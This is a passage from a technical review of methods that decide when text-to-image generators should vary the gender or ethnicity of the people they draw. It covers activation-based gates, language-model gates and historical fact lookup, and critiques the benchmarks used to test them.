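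The gate's signal grows with prompt length, so a long open prompt can pass a threshold that the developer set on short prompts, and the gate then blocks the intervention. Gaintseva and colleagues suggest that the signal grows because more of the picture overlaps with the steering direction by chance. In a second run on the same long templates, the SANA gap was 0.156, three times the value in the table, and raising the threshold by 50% reduced it to 0.074. Gaintseva and colleagues recommend higher thresholds for long prompts, but they used only short prompts to test how well higher thresholds preserve stated genders.

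The weakest result is the 48% reduction for pairs of people on SANA. The gate makes one decision for the whole picture, based on the strongest signal anywhere in it. For "a male doctor talking to a nurse", the region that becomes the doctor should trigger the gate, and the nurse would then keep the model's default gender. Even when the prompt leaves both genders open, EquiSteer adds the same direction everywhere, which should push both people towards the same gender. The test might not reveal this, because CLIP apparently gave each picture a single gender label, so a set with two men in half the pictures and two women in the other half would have no parity gap.

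Gaintseva and colleagues propose a separate gate for each person, using cross-attention maps to find that person's regions. CASteer already uses a similar method to erase concepts, measuring the signal at each region and subtracting the concept only where the signal is positive. In a test with the cartoon dog Snoopy, the signal was high at the regions that became Snoopy and low throughout pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary dog. Telling two people apart is probably harder, because the gate acts at the first step, before the picture shows where each person will be.

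### Stereotypes and implied attributes

The threshold experiment suggests that open prompts for stereotyped jobs often produce a high signal, since all eight test professions are strongly skewed. It can't show that the stereotype is the cause, but *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) provides evidence for this from another part of the network. It compared prompts like "a doctor" with their male and female versions in the middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The neutral prompts for chefs, construction workers and police officers were closer to the male version, while the prompt for teachers was more balanced. The prompts closest to the male version also produced the fewest pictures of women. EquiSteer measures a different layer, but the words reach both through the same text embedding.

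The thresholds add to the problem because two professions, cleaner and counselor, determine what counts as a normal signal for an open prompt. If a test profession is much more strongly associated with men than those two are, its signal could pass the threshold without the word "male" in the prompt. But the gate can't be the only cause of the remaining skew. Without it, technicians on Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had a gap of 0.220, so the steering was also too weak for that profession.

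*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek et al., 2026) provides some support for measuring cross-attention. Zaleska and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from the activations which gender Stable Diffusion 1.5 would draw for "a photo of a person". The classifiers did better with the output of self-attention layers, where regions of the image exchange information with each other, than with the output of cross-attention layers. Zaleska and colleagues conclude that the choice comes from the initial noise and that self-attention turns it into a consistent face. If so, cross-attention mostly reflects the prompt and is less affected by the noise, which is what a gate needs. But "a person" names no profession. With "a CEO", the stereotype comes from the prompt itself, so it should affect cross-attention too.

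They also trained classifiers on a task closer to the gate's. One classifier had to tell activations from "a photo of a man" apart from activations from "a photo of a person" when the model happened to draw a man. It was right only 62% of the time on new images, where guessing would give 50%. For women the figure was 71%, and across eight attributes it ranged from 57% to 89%. These classifiers used averages over the whole picture, while EquiSteer uses the strongest region in a layer chosen for good separation, so the results don't contradict its AUROC. They suggest that a stated attribute and a default can produce similar activations, and that a gate's accuracy depends heavily on where it measures.

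EquiSteer's tests include no implied attributes. Every prompt that should trigger the gate contains a word or phrase for the attribute, such as "male", "elderly" or "wearing a hijab". Nobody has published this method's signal for "a pope", "a king" or "a Viking". The gate might well leave popes alone because the model associates them so strongly with men, but a strong association is also why it wrongly leaves some technicians alone. As with embedding distances, the signal can't show whether a strong association comes from a rule or a stereotype.

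Names and titles fall between stated and implied attributes. Zeng and colleagues also tested prompts like "Sarah, a doctor" and "Ms." followed by a surname. The gender associations broadly agreed with those for "female doctor", but the correlation was weaker for titles (0.72) than for "man" and "woman" (0.92). The researchers attribute this partly to titles signaling gender less strongly in captions. "Ms. Jones, a pilot" might therefore stay below EquiSteer's threshold, and the model could draw a man.

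### Other ways to read the activations

Other researchers have read attributes from a model's activations without using them as a gate. Zaleska and colleagues steer the self-attention layers towards a random gender, age or race, but their method doesn't check whether the prompt already states one. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses a gender classifier, which reads the middle layer of Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, to find prompts that give skewed pictures. EquiSteer's experiments don't cover these two newer models. Both models process text and image tokens together instead of in separate cross-attention layers, so a developer would have to find a new place for EquiSteer's gate.

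A language model can also read the activations. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained one to answer questions about an image while Stable Diffusion 3.5 is still generating it. They used about 2.5 million question-and-answer pairs and tested the language model at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Its accuracy on details from the prompt stayed roughly the same across these steps, while its accuracy on details the prompt left out tended to improve at later steps. A detector could perhaps use that difference to tell a gender stated in the prompt from one the image model chose by default.

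However, this model has two drawbacks as a gate. By step 6, the overall structure of the picture may already be in place, so changing the person's gender could take a stronger intervention than at the start. The training questions also cover only what the picture will show, so the answer "a man" could mean either that the prompt asked for one or that the noise happened to produce one.

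## Using a language model to decide which attributes to vary

Embeddings and activations can't show whether a generator associates a word with men because of a rule, as with "pope", or a stereotype, as with "technician". Some researchers therefore ask a language model which it is before generating the image. The language model needs only the prompt, so this method also works with commercial generators whose internals outsiders can't access.

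### Why a language model may catch implied attributes

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes from CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. Captions under pictures of popes rarely explain who can become pope. A language model has trained on far more text, including encyclopedia articles and histories that state the rule. Friedrich and colleagues therefore use one to make up for the "limited contextual awareness" of encoders like CLIP. They also observed that image models do better with words that contain a gender, like "firewoman", than with words that only imply one, like "pope".

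A language model also processes the whole sentence, so it should handle "una doctora" and "a doctor in a white coat", both of which a word list gets wrong. It can give separate answers for gender and ethnicity, and for each person in a scene, such as a doctor and a nurse. However, its training text contains stereotypes about CEOs as well as rules about who can be pope, and either could determine its answer.

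### DivBench's fill-in-the-blank gate

Alongside the DivBench prompts, Friedrich and colleagues published a gate built on Llama 3, an openly available language model, in July 2025. It works as follows:

1. A program inserts the subject of the prompt into a sentence with blanks, such as "The face of a pope is that of a ___ person from ___ descent."
2. Llama 3 fills the blanks with genders and races, and the program stores them as a small dictionary.
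3. The program repeats this several times and takes a majority vote, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next.
4. The values that win the vote control how the image model treats the prompt.

The dictionary should contain both genders and every race for "a farmer", but only "male" for "a pope". The blanks can also hold just some of the options, such as African and Western for a Roman legionary, which a yes-or-no gate can't represent.

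Friedrich and colleagues use the result in two ways. A context-aware version of Fair Diffusion keeps the user's prompt and steers the image only on attributes that the language model classifies as open. Prompt rewriting adds the chosen values to the text, so "a farmer" might become "a female farmer of Indian descent".

A majority vote corrects occasional errors but not a consistent stereotype. Suppose Llama 3 gave only "male" for "a CEO" in 60% of its answers. A vote over five answers would then return only "male" 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 answers would do so about 85% of the time. Using more answers would make the gate more consistent, but it would also make the gate wrong more often for this prompt.

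### Measuring both errors

To compare these methods, Friedrich and colleagues generated 100 images for each of DivBench's 60 prompts: 20 open ones, 20 with an assigned gender and 20 with an assigned race. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, labelled each person as one of two genders and one of four races. The scores are

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{predicted labels}}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{true labels}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

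The predicted labels are the values found in the images, and the true labels are the values the prompt permits. For "farmer", all four races are true labels. If the images show only Western and Indian farmers, both labels are correct, so precision is 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. For "pope", the only true gender label is "male". If the images show men and women, precision is 1/2 = 0.5 and recall is 1/1 = 1. Low recall therefore indicates under-diversification, and low precision indicates over-diversification. The F1 score is 0.67 in both examples.

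Precision depends on the 40 prompts with an assigned attribute, because an open prompt permits every value and so can't lower it. Recall depends almost entirely on the 20 open prompts, because a prompt with one permitted value lowers recall only if the generator never draws that value. The scores also have a floor, since a generator that draws only men for every open prompt still has a gender recall of 0.5.

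The formulas seem to count which labels occur, not how often. If so, a set of images showing 97 Western farmers and one from each other group would have perfect recall, and one mislabelled image of a pope would halve that prompt's precision. With 100 images per prompt, a judge that mislabelled 2% of faces at random would produce at least one wrong label in about 87% of perfectly consistent sets. Most generators still scored high on precision, so Friedrich and colleagues probably ignored rare labels or counted images in some other way, but they don't describe a rule for this.

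### Random steering, context-aware steering, rewriting and Firefly

Friedrich and colleagues chart the scores without giving a table of values, so their written ranking is the clearest record of the results. They first tested nine generators without intervention. Nearly all had high precision and differed mainly in recall. The exception was Adobe's Firefly, which had the highest recall but noticeably lower precision. This fits the images of Black Vikings and Founding Fathers that journalists had generated with it. DALL-E 3 had the second-highest F1 score, after Firefly, mainly because of its precision, which agrees with OpenAI's own tests of the model.

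Firefly's first place depends on F1 weighting the two errors equally. A developer who thinks generating a female pope is a worse error than defaulting to a male CEO would rank the generators differently.

The second comparison applied the interventions to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Prompt rewriting had the highest precision, recall and F1. Context-aware steering came second on precision and F1 but had lower recall than both rewriting and Firefly. Random steering had lower precision than either context-aware method because it changed attributes the prompt had already determined.

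This supports checking the prompt first, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the check. A gate that blocks the intervention for "a pope" leaves the image model's output unchanged, while rewriting can add "male" and so correct the output when the model would have drawn a woman. Some of rewriting's lead in precision may therefore come from the added words rather than from better decisions about when to intervene.

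### How far to trust the ranking

Debatable labels penalize a language model for getting the facts right, and with 20 prompts per group, each one matters. For example, "olympic medal winner" is assigned a race. If Llama 3 sensibly left race open and the pictures showed all four groups, that prompt would have a precision of 0.25, assuming the label permits one race, which would lower the average for the 20 race prompts by nearly 0.04. "Suffragette" is in the same group, although Sophia Duleep Singh, one of the best-known British suffragettes, was the daughter of an Indian maharaja.

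The vision model is another source of error. LLaVA could rely on clothes as well as faces and label anyone in papal robes as a man, which would hide the over-diversification the test is meant to detect. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that such models have their own biases but report no comparison with human labels.

They also don't report how many of Llama 3's 60 dictionaries matched the benchmark's labels. That count would measure the gate directly, without any images, and show how often the language model answered with its own stereotype. The fill-in-the-blank sentence seems to encourage such answers, because "The face of a CEO is that of a" leads to a description of a typical CEO. Rewriting's high recall suggests that Llama 3 mostly avoided the problem on the 20 open prompts, but it doesn't give a rate.

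Nearly all of DivBench's entries are bare labels such as "farmer" and "samurai". A user's prompt usually describes a scene, so a working system would first have to find the person in it. The template also assumes that the prompt contains a person, so "The face of a potato king" would be given a gender and a descent.

### FairT2I's list of missing details

A different design asks the language model for everything that the prompt leaves out. Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, begin by splitting image generation into two parts:

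$$p(x \mid y) = \sum_{z \in Z} p(x \mid z, y)\; p(z \mid y)$$

Here $y$ is the prompt, $x$ is the image, and $z$ is the value of an attribute that the prompt doesn't specify, such as gender. The term $p(z \mid y)$ is the probability of each gender given the prompt, and $p(x \mid z, y)$ is the probability of a particular image given the prompt and that gender. If 97% of the CEOs a generator draws are men, the skew is in $p(z \mid y)$. FairT2I replaces $p(z \mid y)$ with a distribution the developer chooses and keeps $p(x \mid z, y)$ unchanged.

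In practice, a program draws a value of $z$ and adds it to the end of the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". The image model then generates a picture from the longer text. For the distribution, Sakurai and Sato propose

$$p(z \mid y) = \frac{\exp(s(y,z)/T)}{\sum_{z'} \exp(s(y,z')/T)}$$

where $s$ is a score for how well the value fits the prompt and $T$ controls how even the result is. If $s$ is the logarithm of each group's real share, $T = 1$ reproduces the statistics. For US chief executives, 31% of whom are women, $T = 2$ would raise the share of women to about 40%, and a very large $T$ would bring it close to half. The experiments used equal shares.

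The language model's instructions include the test for whether to vary an attribute. The model must list each kind of detail that the prompt doesn't specify but an image generator would add, along with all the possible values, and then remove any entry with only one value. For "a male nurse", gender shouldn't be on the list, because the prompt specifies it. For "a pope", the model should remove gender, because its only value would be "male".

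Sakurai and Sato tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Twenty people rated sets of nine images on a scale from 1 to 5. For occupations, the diversity rating rose from 2.79 without the method to 3.92 with GPT-4o and 3.75 with DeepSeek-V3. The rating for matching the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79 with GPT-4o and 3.93 with DeepSeek-V3. In a separate test with 210 images of CEOs, the share classified as white men fell from about 86% to 24% with GPT-4o. The classifier used in that test compares each image with sample portraits and treats "White" and "Caucasian" as different groups, so its finer distinctions are not very informative.

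### Two ways the list can be wrong

The two language models differed greatly in the genders they listed for 131 occupations:

| Genders listed | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Female, male and non-binary | 109 | 13 |
| Female and male | 22 | 83 |
| Male only | 0 | 21 |
| Female only | 0 | 14 |

The occupations come from US labour statistics, so few if any require a particular gender. DeepSeek-V3 still gave only one gender for 35 of them, or 27%. For these, FairT2I's last rule removes gender from the list, so the image model's skewed default remains. DivBench's experiment couldn't measure this stereotype problem.

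The effect is visible in the images of nurses. Without the method, the five most common categories were all women and made up 95% of the images. With DeepSeek-V3, the top five were again all women and made up 94%, although their ethnicities had changed. With GPT-4o, at least 45% of the nurses were men. Sakurai and Sato suggest that DeepSeek-V3 may have overcorrected in favour of women. A simpler explanation is that it listed only "female" for nurses, so the program never varied their gender. DeepSeek-V3 dates from late 2024, and GPT-4o had no such cases, so the 27% reflects the choice of language model more than the method.

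The opposite error occurred with the prompt "inspiration". GPT-4o listed gender, race, age, profession and four other categories, and the resulting pictures no longer conveyed inspiration. Sakurai and Sato blame the example in the instructions, which lists values for gender, race and age. The instructions also tell the language model to think carefully so that it misses nothing, which probably encourages long lists.

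It is unclear whether FairT2I reliably skips stated attributes. The occupation prompts don't state any. The other prompts come from Parti Prompts, a general collection with subjects as varied as cars and knights, and the raters judged only how well the images matched the prompts overall. That rating fell slightly, from 4.16 to 4.02, but the drop could have many causes. Prompts like "a male nurse" would settle the question, but the experiments include no separate results for them.

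### Language models that add their own assumptions

Some newer generators already use a language model to turn the prompt into the vectors that guide the image. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested four such generators and four without a language model, and found that those with one were more skewed on average. The two groups also differ in many other ways, including their training data, so this comparison alone can't show that the language models caused the difference.

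Stronger evidence comes from turning the systems' vectors for neutral job prompts back into words. The resulting text often contained gendered terms that no user had written, and these terms agreed with the people in the pictures 64% of the time. The system prompt, which tells the language model to elaborate on what the user typed, causes only a small part of the skew. Removing it lowered the average skew from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA 1.5, on a scale where 0 means equal shares.

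Park and colleagues' remedy, FairPro, has the language model identify stereotypes that each prompt might trigger, then write instructions for that prompt to vary only what the user left open. For "a female data engineer", the instructions should preserve her gender and vary her age, ethnicity and appearance. FairPro lowered the average skew to 0.844 in Qwen-Image and 0.790 in SANA 1.5, but the pictures remained far from balanced. Because the scoring leaves out any attribute that the prompt states, the only evidence that "a male art teacher" stays male is a set of example pictures.

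Park and colleagues also tried simpler approaches on neutral occupation prompts. Adding a fixed instruction to be fair increased the skew in both generators, from 0.859 to 0.880 in one and from 0.857 to 0.872 in the other. Rewriting the user's prompt barely changed the skew, which seems to contradict DivBench, where rewriting did best. The results probably differ because DivBench's rewriting puts specific attribute values into the prompt, whereas in Park and colleagues' example, "A doctor" becomes "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't tell the image model what gender or descent to draw.

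### Counting without a gate: DebiasPI

Even when a language model recognizes that a prompt leaves gender open, it may be bad at choosing genders in equal shares. In *DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2024), DALL-E 3 drew men for 98.5% of 200 headlines about career success. Offering it a choice between "male" and "female" reduced the share to 71%, and asking for half of each reduced it to 56%.

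DebiasPI therefore leaves the counting to a program. The user sets a quota for each group, and the program subtracts one whenever that group appears. Once a quota reaches zero, the program instructs DALL-E 3 to stop drawing that group. In a run of 50 images with nine races, each race appeared five or six times. The control was less exact for an uneven target. A request for 90% white people produced 80% (40 out of 50).

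DebiasPI doesn't check whether a prompt leaves gender or ethnicity open before it applies quotas. Bonna and colleagues had ChatGPT write the headlines without names, genders or races, so those attributes were always open. If a user requested 50 popes with equal gender quotas, the program would generate 25 men and then require the other 25 to be women. Accurate counting makes this problem worse because it enforces the quotas on prompts that should be exempt.

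### One yes-or-no question: VersusDebias

*VersusDebias* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes a gate and measures it separately. A small language model, fine-tuned on 500 sample dialogues, identifies the part of each prompt that might trigger a bias, such as an occupation, or outputs "none" if there are no people. It then classifies whether the prompt already contains a protected attribute (gender, race or age) and picks the closest match from a list of 103 occupations. If the prompt is eligible, the program adds an attribute from a list prepared for that occupation.

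The chosen model, Qwen2-1.5B, answered the yes-or-no question correctly 98.65% of the time, which corresponds to one error in 74 prompts. It also recognized every prompt without people. The 98.65% figure is one of the few published accuracy results for a gate of this kind, but the test was small, and the paper doesn't report whether the error would have led to too much or too little diversification.

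With only one answer per prompt, the program can't handle gender, race and age separately. Luo and colleagues don't explain what it does after a "yes". If it leaves the whole prompt alone, images of "a male nurse" keep the image model's skewed default for race.

A language model trained to find stated attributes is likely to miss implied ones. "A pope" contains no word for gender, so the model may well report that gender is unspecified. The program might then add "female" because women are under-represented in the generator's pictures of clergy, the closest occupation on the list. A language model can detect implied attributes only if its instructions or training examples cover them.

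### Leaving the choice to the user

All of these gates rely on a guess about what the user would accept. Nizam and Davis reduce the need to guess by letting the user declare a target. Their language model also identifies which demographic attributes are relevant to the prompt, and gives sources and a confidence score for the statistics it finds. In their example for "a doctor", it proposes 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. A developer could have the system ask the user when the score is low, although a language model's stated confidence may not reflect its accuracy.

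*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, October 2026) lets the user decide what should vary. It first shows several ordinary images for the prompt, and the user then describes the desired variation in free text or picks a suggestion. Given the same scene of people around a table, one user wanted to vary "people's ethnicity", while another wanted different laptops and camera angles. A language model writes a separate prompt for each image in the new set, and the user can accept the result or try again.

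The researchers trained that language model by having it write eight candidate sets of prompts per request, generating the images and reinforcing the sets that scored above average. The score is

$$r = D_a - \lambda L_{\text{align}} - \mu L_{\text{len}} - \eta L_{\text{pref}}$$

where $D_a$ measures how much the images differ in the requested respect $a$. The other terms penalize images that match the user's prompt less well than ordinary ones do, overlong prompts, and images that people would probably like less. The match penalty is essential. Without any penalties, the diversity score rose from 0.333 to 0.617, but the score for matching the prompt collapsed from 0.865 to 0.228.

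Khanuja and colleagues tested T-DIG on 405 requests written by 58 participants. On four openly available generators, it increased variation in the requested attribute to 2.3 times its usual level on average, while the match with the prompt fell by less than 2%. In side-by-side comparisons, raters found its images more varied than a competing method's in 64% to 96% of cases. It also worked on GPT Image 2, a current commercial system, where it added more variation than asking GPT-5.5 to write the prompts. These averages cover attributes ranging from dog breeds to camera angles, so they don't measure how well T-DIG varies ethnicity or gender in particular.

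If the user asks to vary only ethnicity, nothing directs T-DIG to change the gender of "a male nurse". But apart from the general penalty for a poor match, it doesn't check whether a request conflicts with the prompt. A user who asks for ethnic variation among Vikings will probably get it, which is fine if they want a reinterpretation. Khanuja and colleagues note that such requests can counteract uniform defaults but could also produce stereotyped pictures, and that T-DIG adds no safety filter of its own.

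The larger drawback is that users have to ask for a change, so those who don't notice that every doctor is a man, or don't mind, will keep getting the skewed default. Because T-DIG's suggestions take the first images into account, they could make the skew easier to notice, but the user still has to accept one. Someone who wants only one picture of a doctor is even less likely to notice, because a single picture can't reveal a skew.

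## Looking up historical facts before adding diversity

Sometimes the historical record determines who should be in a picture even when no word in the prompt and no rule does. The prompt "A labourer laying track for the Central Pacific Railroad in 1867" doesn't specify an ethnicity, and no law restricted the job to one group, but most of those labourers were Chinese immigrants. An image generator might show a white man by default, and choosing ethnicities with equal probability would mostly produce people from groups that were barely present. A language model may be able to supply this fact. If it can't, a program can look it up before choosing what to vary.

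*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DoFaiR, a benchmark for such prompts, and proposes a method that adds historical facts to the diversity intervention.

### How DoFaiR establishes who was present

Each of DoFaiR's 756 entries pairs a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. The label gives the dominant race or gender in that group and every race or gender involved. There are 600 entries for race and 156 for gender. Wan and colleagues produced them mostly automatically:

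1. GPT-4o listed famous events for each combination of period (between 1700 and 2024), region and majority group, and named three groups of participants for each event.
2. GPT-4o wrote search queries about who those participants were. A program ran the queries through Google and kept only passages from Wikipedia.
3. GPT-4o read the passages and named the dominant and involved groups, citing evidence for each.
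4. The researchers deleted answers without evidence, and entries that had no answers left. They also removed participant groups with names like "Female workers", which state the gender, and balanced the rest across six regions.

Two student volunteers checked 100 of the race entries and 30 of the gender entries, and judged about 93% of the labels correct. Labels for dominant gender scored lowest, at 88%. The students mainly compared GPT-4o's answers with the documents it had used, and searched further only when those weren't enough, so the check would miss some errors in the documents.

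Wan and colleagues test a generator by asking it for a picture of the faces of representative people from the group. FairFace, a face classifier, then labels each face with one of seven races and one of two genders.

### What the scores measure

The main score is the accuracy for involved groups. For each picture, it counts the groups that are correctly shown and those that are correctly absent:

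$$\text{Involved accuracy} = \text{average over images of}\ \frac{\text{groups correctly shown} + \text{groups correctly absent}}{\text{all possible groups}}$$

Dominant accuracy uses the same formula, but counts whether each group is correctly the most common one in the picture or correctly not. A third score, the diversity divergence, measures whether the picture shows too many groups or too few:

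$$\text{Divergence} = \text{average over images of}\ \frac{\text{groups shown} - \text{groups in the label}}{\text{all possible groups}}$$

A divergence of zero is best. These invented cases show how the two scores behave with seven racial groups:

| Groups in the label | Groups in the picture | Involved accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 7/7 = 100% | 0 |
| White | White, Black, East Asian | 5/7 = 71% | +29% |
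| White | East Asian | 5/7 = 71% | 0 |
| White, Black | White | 6/7 = 86% | −14% |

The third picture shows entirely the wrong people, but its divergence is perfect and its accuracy is the same as the second picture's. Positive and negative divergences also cancel out in the average, so a generator could score zero by showing too many groups in half its pictures and too few in the other half.

The accuracy scores are also hard to interpret on their own, so differences between methods are more informative. Because DoFaiR's race labels contain about 2.3 groups on average, a picture of one racial group chosen at random would score about 63%, and a picture that showed just one of the correct groups would score about 82%.

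### What an unconditional diversity instruction did

Wan and colleagues tested two instructions adapted from earlier research, adding them to every prompt whether or not it left race or gender open. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups". The other added the condition that anyone could belong to the group "irrespective of their skin color or races". The table shows the results for race on DALL-E 3, along with three attempts to fix the problems the instructions caused.

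| Added to the prompt | Dominant accuracy | Involved accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.38% | 64.90% | 18.98% |
| "Diverse groups" | 72.29% | 56.63% | 28.44% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.94% | 64.81% | 21.08% |
| The same, with recalled facts | 80.03% | 66.09% | 21.95% |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 78.18% | 68.55% | 14.95% |
| "Irrespective of race" | 72.15% | 56.39% | 31.01% |
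| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 79.14% | 62.92% | 23.51% |
| The same, with recalled facts | 77.14% | 60.89% | 26.28% |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 81.06% | 69.46% | 14.40% |

Both instructions lowered involved accuracy by more than eight points, or about 0.6 more wrong groups per picture. Averaged over the two instructions, 54.7% of the race entries became more diverse, and 63.8% of those became less accurate, so about 35% of all race entries did both. In the other entries that gained diversity, some of the added people presumably belonged there.

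Even without an instruction, DALL-E 3's pictures showed about 1.3 more racial groups than the labels. Part of this excess may come from errors by the classifier, FairFace. If it misjudged 5% of faces, a picture with ten faces would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, which could be enough to add a group. The baseline may also have included a diversity intervention, because DALL-E's API rewrites prompts before drawing, which is why Shaw and colleagues avoided it in their own experiment. If the baseline did include one, the table understates how much intervening reduces accuracy on historical prompts.

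Stable Diffusion 2.0, which doesn't rewrite prompts, lost less accuracy. Its involved accuracy for race fell from 63.70% to 60.79% with one instruction and to 58.56% with the other. It may have followed the instructions less closely.

The results for gender are less reliable. With the "diverse groups" instruction, all four of DALL-E 3's scores match Stable Diffusion's to two decimal places, almost certainly because someone copied a row by mistake. This also affects the paper's headline claim that diversity instructions increase divergence by 181.66%, which is the average of the relative increases in DALL-E 3's four rows, including the doubtful one. For race alone, the average increase is about 57%.

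### Fact-Augmented Intervention

Wan and colleagues' remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, keeps the diversity instruction and adds a description of who was historically present. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with a prompt that already contains the diversity instruction.
2. It gets facts about the participants in one of two ways. In the version with recalled facts, GPT-4o is asked directly for the racial or gender distribution of the group. In the version with retrieved facts, the program first searches Wikipedia, and GPT-4o answers from the passages it finds.
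3. GPT-4o summarizes its answer as an instruction to the image model.
4. The program adds this to the end of the prompt, and DALL-E 3 draws the picture.

The method changes the content of the intervention instead of switching it off. This suits cases where the demographics are only partly constrained, such as the Roman legionaries, because GPT-4o can write that most of the people should be from one group and a few from another.

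The diversity instruction can contradict the historical facts. For an event with only white participants, DALL-E 3 receives a request for diverse racial groups followed by a request for white people only. A gate would remove the diversity request. Wan and colleagues didn't test the facts without a diversity instruction, so it is unclear whether keeping the instruction helps or harms.

The added text was also more than Stable Diffusion 2.0 could handle, so the model produced distorted faces and unnatural colours. FairFace then had difficulty detecting faces to classify, so all results for this method come from DALL-E 3.

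### Retrieval compared with recall and reasoning

Retrieved facts gave the highest involved accuracy for race, at 68.55% or 69.46% depending on the diversity instruction. Both exceed the 64.90% DALL-E 3 reached with no diversity instruction, so retrieval seems to have corrected some of the model's own errors as well as those the instruction caused.

Wan and colleagues also tried having a language model reason step by step without giving it any facts. They consider this a failure, because the model could infer that only men had taken part in an event and then, following the diversity instruction, plan how to change that. In their results for race, however, reasoning restored nearly all the accuracy lost to one instruction and about three quarters of that lost to the other.

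Recalled facts were not clearly better than reasoning. They scored 1.3 points higher with the "diverse groups" instruction and 2.0 points lower with the "irrespective" instruction, although the paper describes both versions of its method as better than reasoning. Facts made more difference for gender. The "irrespective" instruction lowered accuracy from 78.36% to 69.72%. Reasoning raised it to only 71.83%, while recalled facts raised it to 78.08% and retrieved facts to 79.25%.

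Retrieval's lead over recall doesn't come only from the documents, because only the retrieval prompt includes an instruction for GPT-4o to think step by step. Testing retrieval without that instruction, or recall with it, would separate the two effects.

A more serious problem is that the retrieval version finds its facts in the same way that Wan and colleagues made the labels, using the same query-writing procedure, encyclopedia and language model. If a Wikipedia passage led GPT-4o to a wrong label, it could also lead GPT-4o to write the same mistake into the prompt, and the benchmark would count the resulting picture as correct. The version that relies on facts the model recalls benefits less from this overlap. A fairer test would use labels from historians, or at least from sources that the method can't search.

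The comparison may also involve different sets of pictures. With only two genders, each picture's accuracy is 0, 0.5 or 1, so only certain numbers of pictures could produce the published percentages. If each of the 156 entries had one picture, the scores fit at most 134 pictures for the DALL-E 3 baseline and at most 106 for retrieval with the "irrespective" instruction. DALL-E 3 may have refused some prompts, or FairFace may have found no faces in some pictures. If the missing pictures were mostly of difficult events, retrieval would look better than it is.

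### Why a lookup still needs a gate

DoFaiR contains only historical prompts, so it can't test whether the method keeps images diverse when a prompt leaves gender or ethnicity open. A generator that stopped varying people altogether could still do well on many of the entries. Wan and colleagues describe their method as preserving diversity, but their evidence is about matching the diversity of historical groups.

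Applying the method to every prompt could even bring back the skew it is supposed to work around. For "a nurse", the program would ask GPT-4o for the gender distribution of nurses. GPT-4o would probably answer that most are women, and would then tell the image model to draw mostly women. The answer would be accurate, but the user didn't ask for the actual gender distribution. The program therefore has to decide first whether the prompt calls for a historical record, and look up the facts only if it does.

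*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, separates the two kinds of request. It uses 19 real-world statistics to create objective queries, which test whether a model knows the facts, and subjective queries, where the model shouldn't apply a group's statistics to an individual. It also proves a trade-off between factuality and fairness as it defines them. This is expected if the facts are skewed and fairness means variety, since one set of pictures can't match both. But a generator with a reliable gate can follow the record for one prompt and vary the people for another.

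The lookup also needs something specific to search for. DoFaiR always supplies a named event and a group of participants, but a user may type "a person farming in the 18th century". *Synthetic History* reports that no reliable factual baseline could be established for such broad prompts across all regions and periods, and uses language model estimates instead. The average error of these estimates depends on the model. It was 4.64 points for GPT-4o and close to that for Llama 3.2, but 6.93 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.66 for Qwen2.5.

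### When the sources don't say who was there

Historical sources often leave out people who were present. Black sailors served in the British fleet at Trafalgar, and a relief on Nelson's Column depicts one, but an article about the battle's tactics probably wouldn't mention them. If a lookup found only that article, the image model might be instructed to draw an entirely white crew.

DoFaiR can't measure this kind of failure. GPT-4o had to cite evidence that a group was involved, and the researchers deleted answers without any. A group that Wikipedia doesn't mention therefore apparently counts as absent, so an accurate picture of a Black sailor could lower the score. The researchers also deleted entries with no evidence at all, so the benchmark never tests what the method does when its search finds nothing useful.

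The retrieved documents often won't contain a demographic distribution. The retrieval prompt has GPT-4o give one anyway, with no option to say it is missing, so the model will probably guess. A safer design would let it answer "unknown", and then either ask the user or fall back on a broad range of people plausible for the time and place.

Shaw and colleagues' interface, which offers users unexpected interpretations of their prompts, uses Wikipedia to add possibilities instead of ruling them out. It finds 50 pages related to the subject of the prompt, filters them for relevance, and ranks them by how controversial they are, measured as the number of edits divided by the number of different editors. GPT-4o reads sections of the 20 most controversial pages and writes a possible depiction for each, with its source and a reason. Users said that a chosen image had expanded their original intention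 21% of the time with this interface, compared with 7% when a language model added diversity automatically. For the sailors, a page on Black people in the Royal Navy could lead to a suggestion that a search for the typical crew would miss. However, a controversial page may be inaccurate, and users have to be willing to read the reasons.

### Tests on newer generators

The DoFaiR experiments used DALL-E 3, from 2023, and Stable Diffusion 2.0, from 2022, and nobody appears to have repeated them on a current generator. The closest match is Fu and colleagues' small test of historical prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, described earlier. Its medieval blacksmith prompt is a good case for looking up the facts. Fu and colleagues treat the prompt as implying a man, but medieval records also mention women at the forge, often smiths' wives and widows, so some of the female blacksmiths they count as historical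 errors may be defensible.

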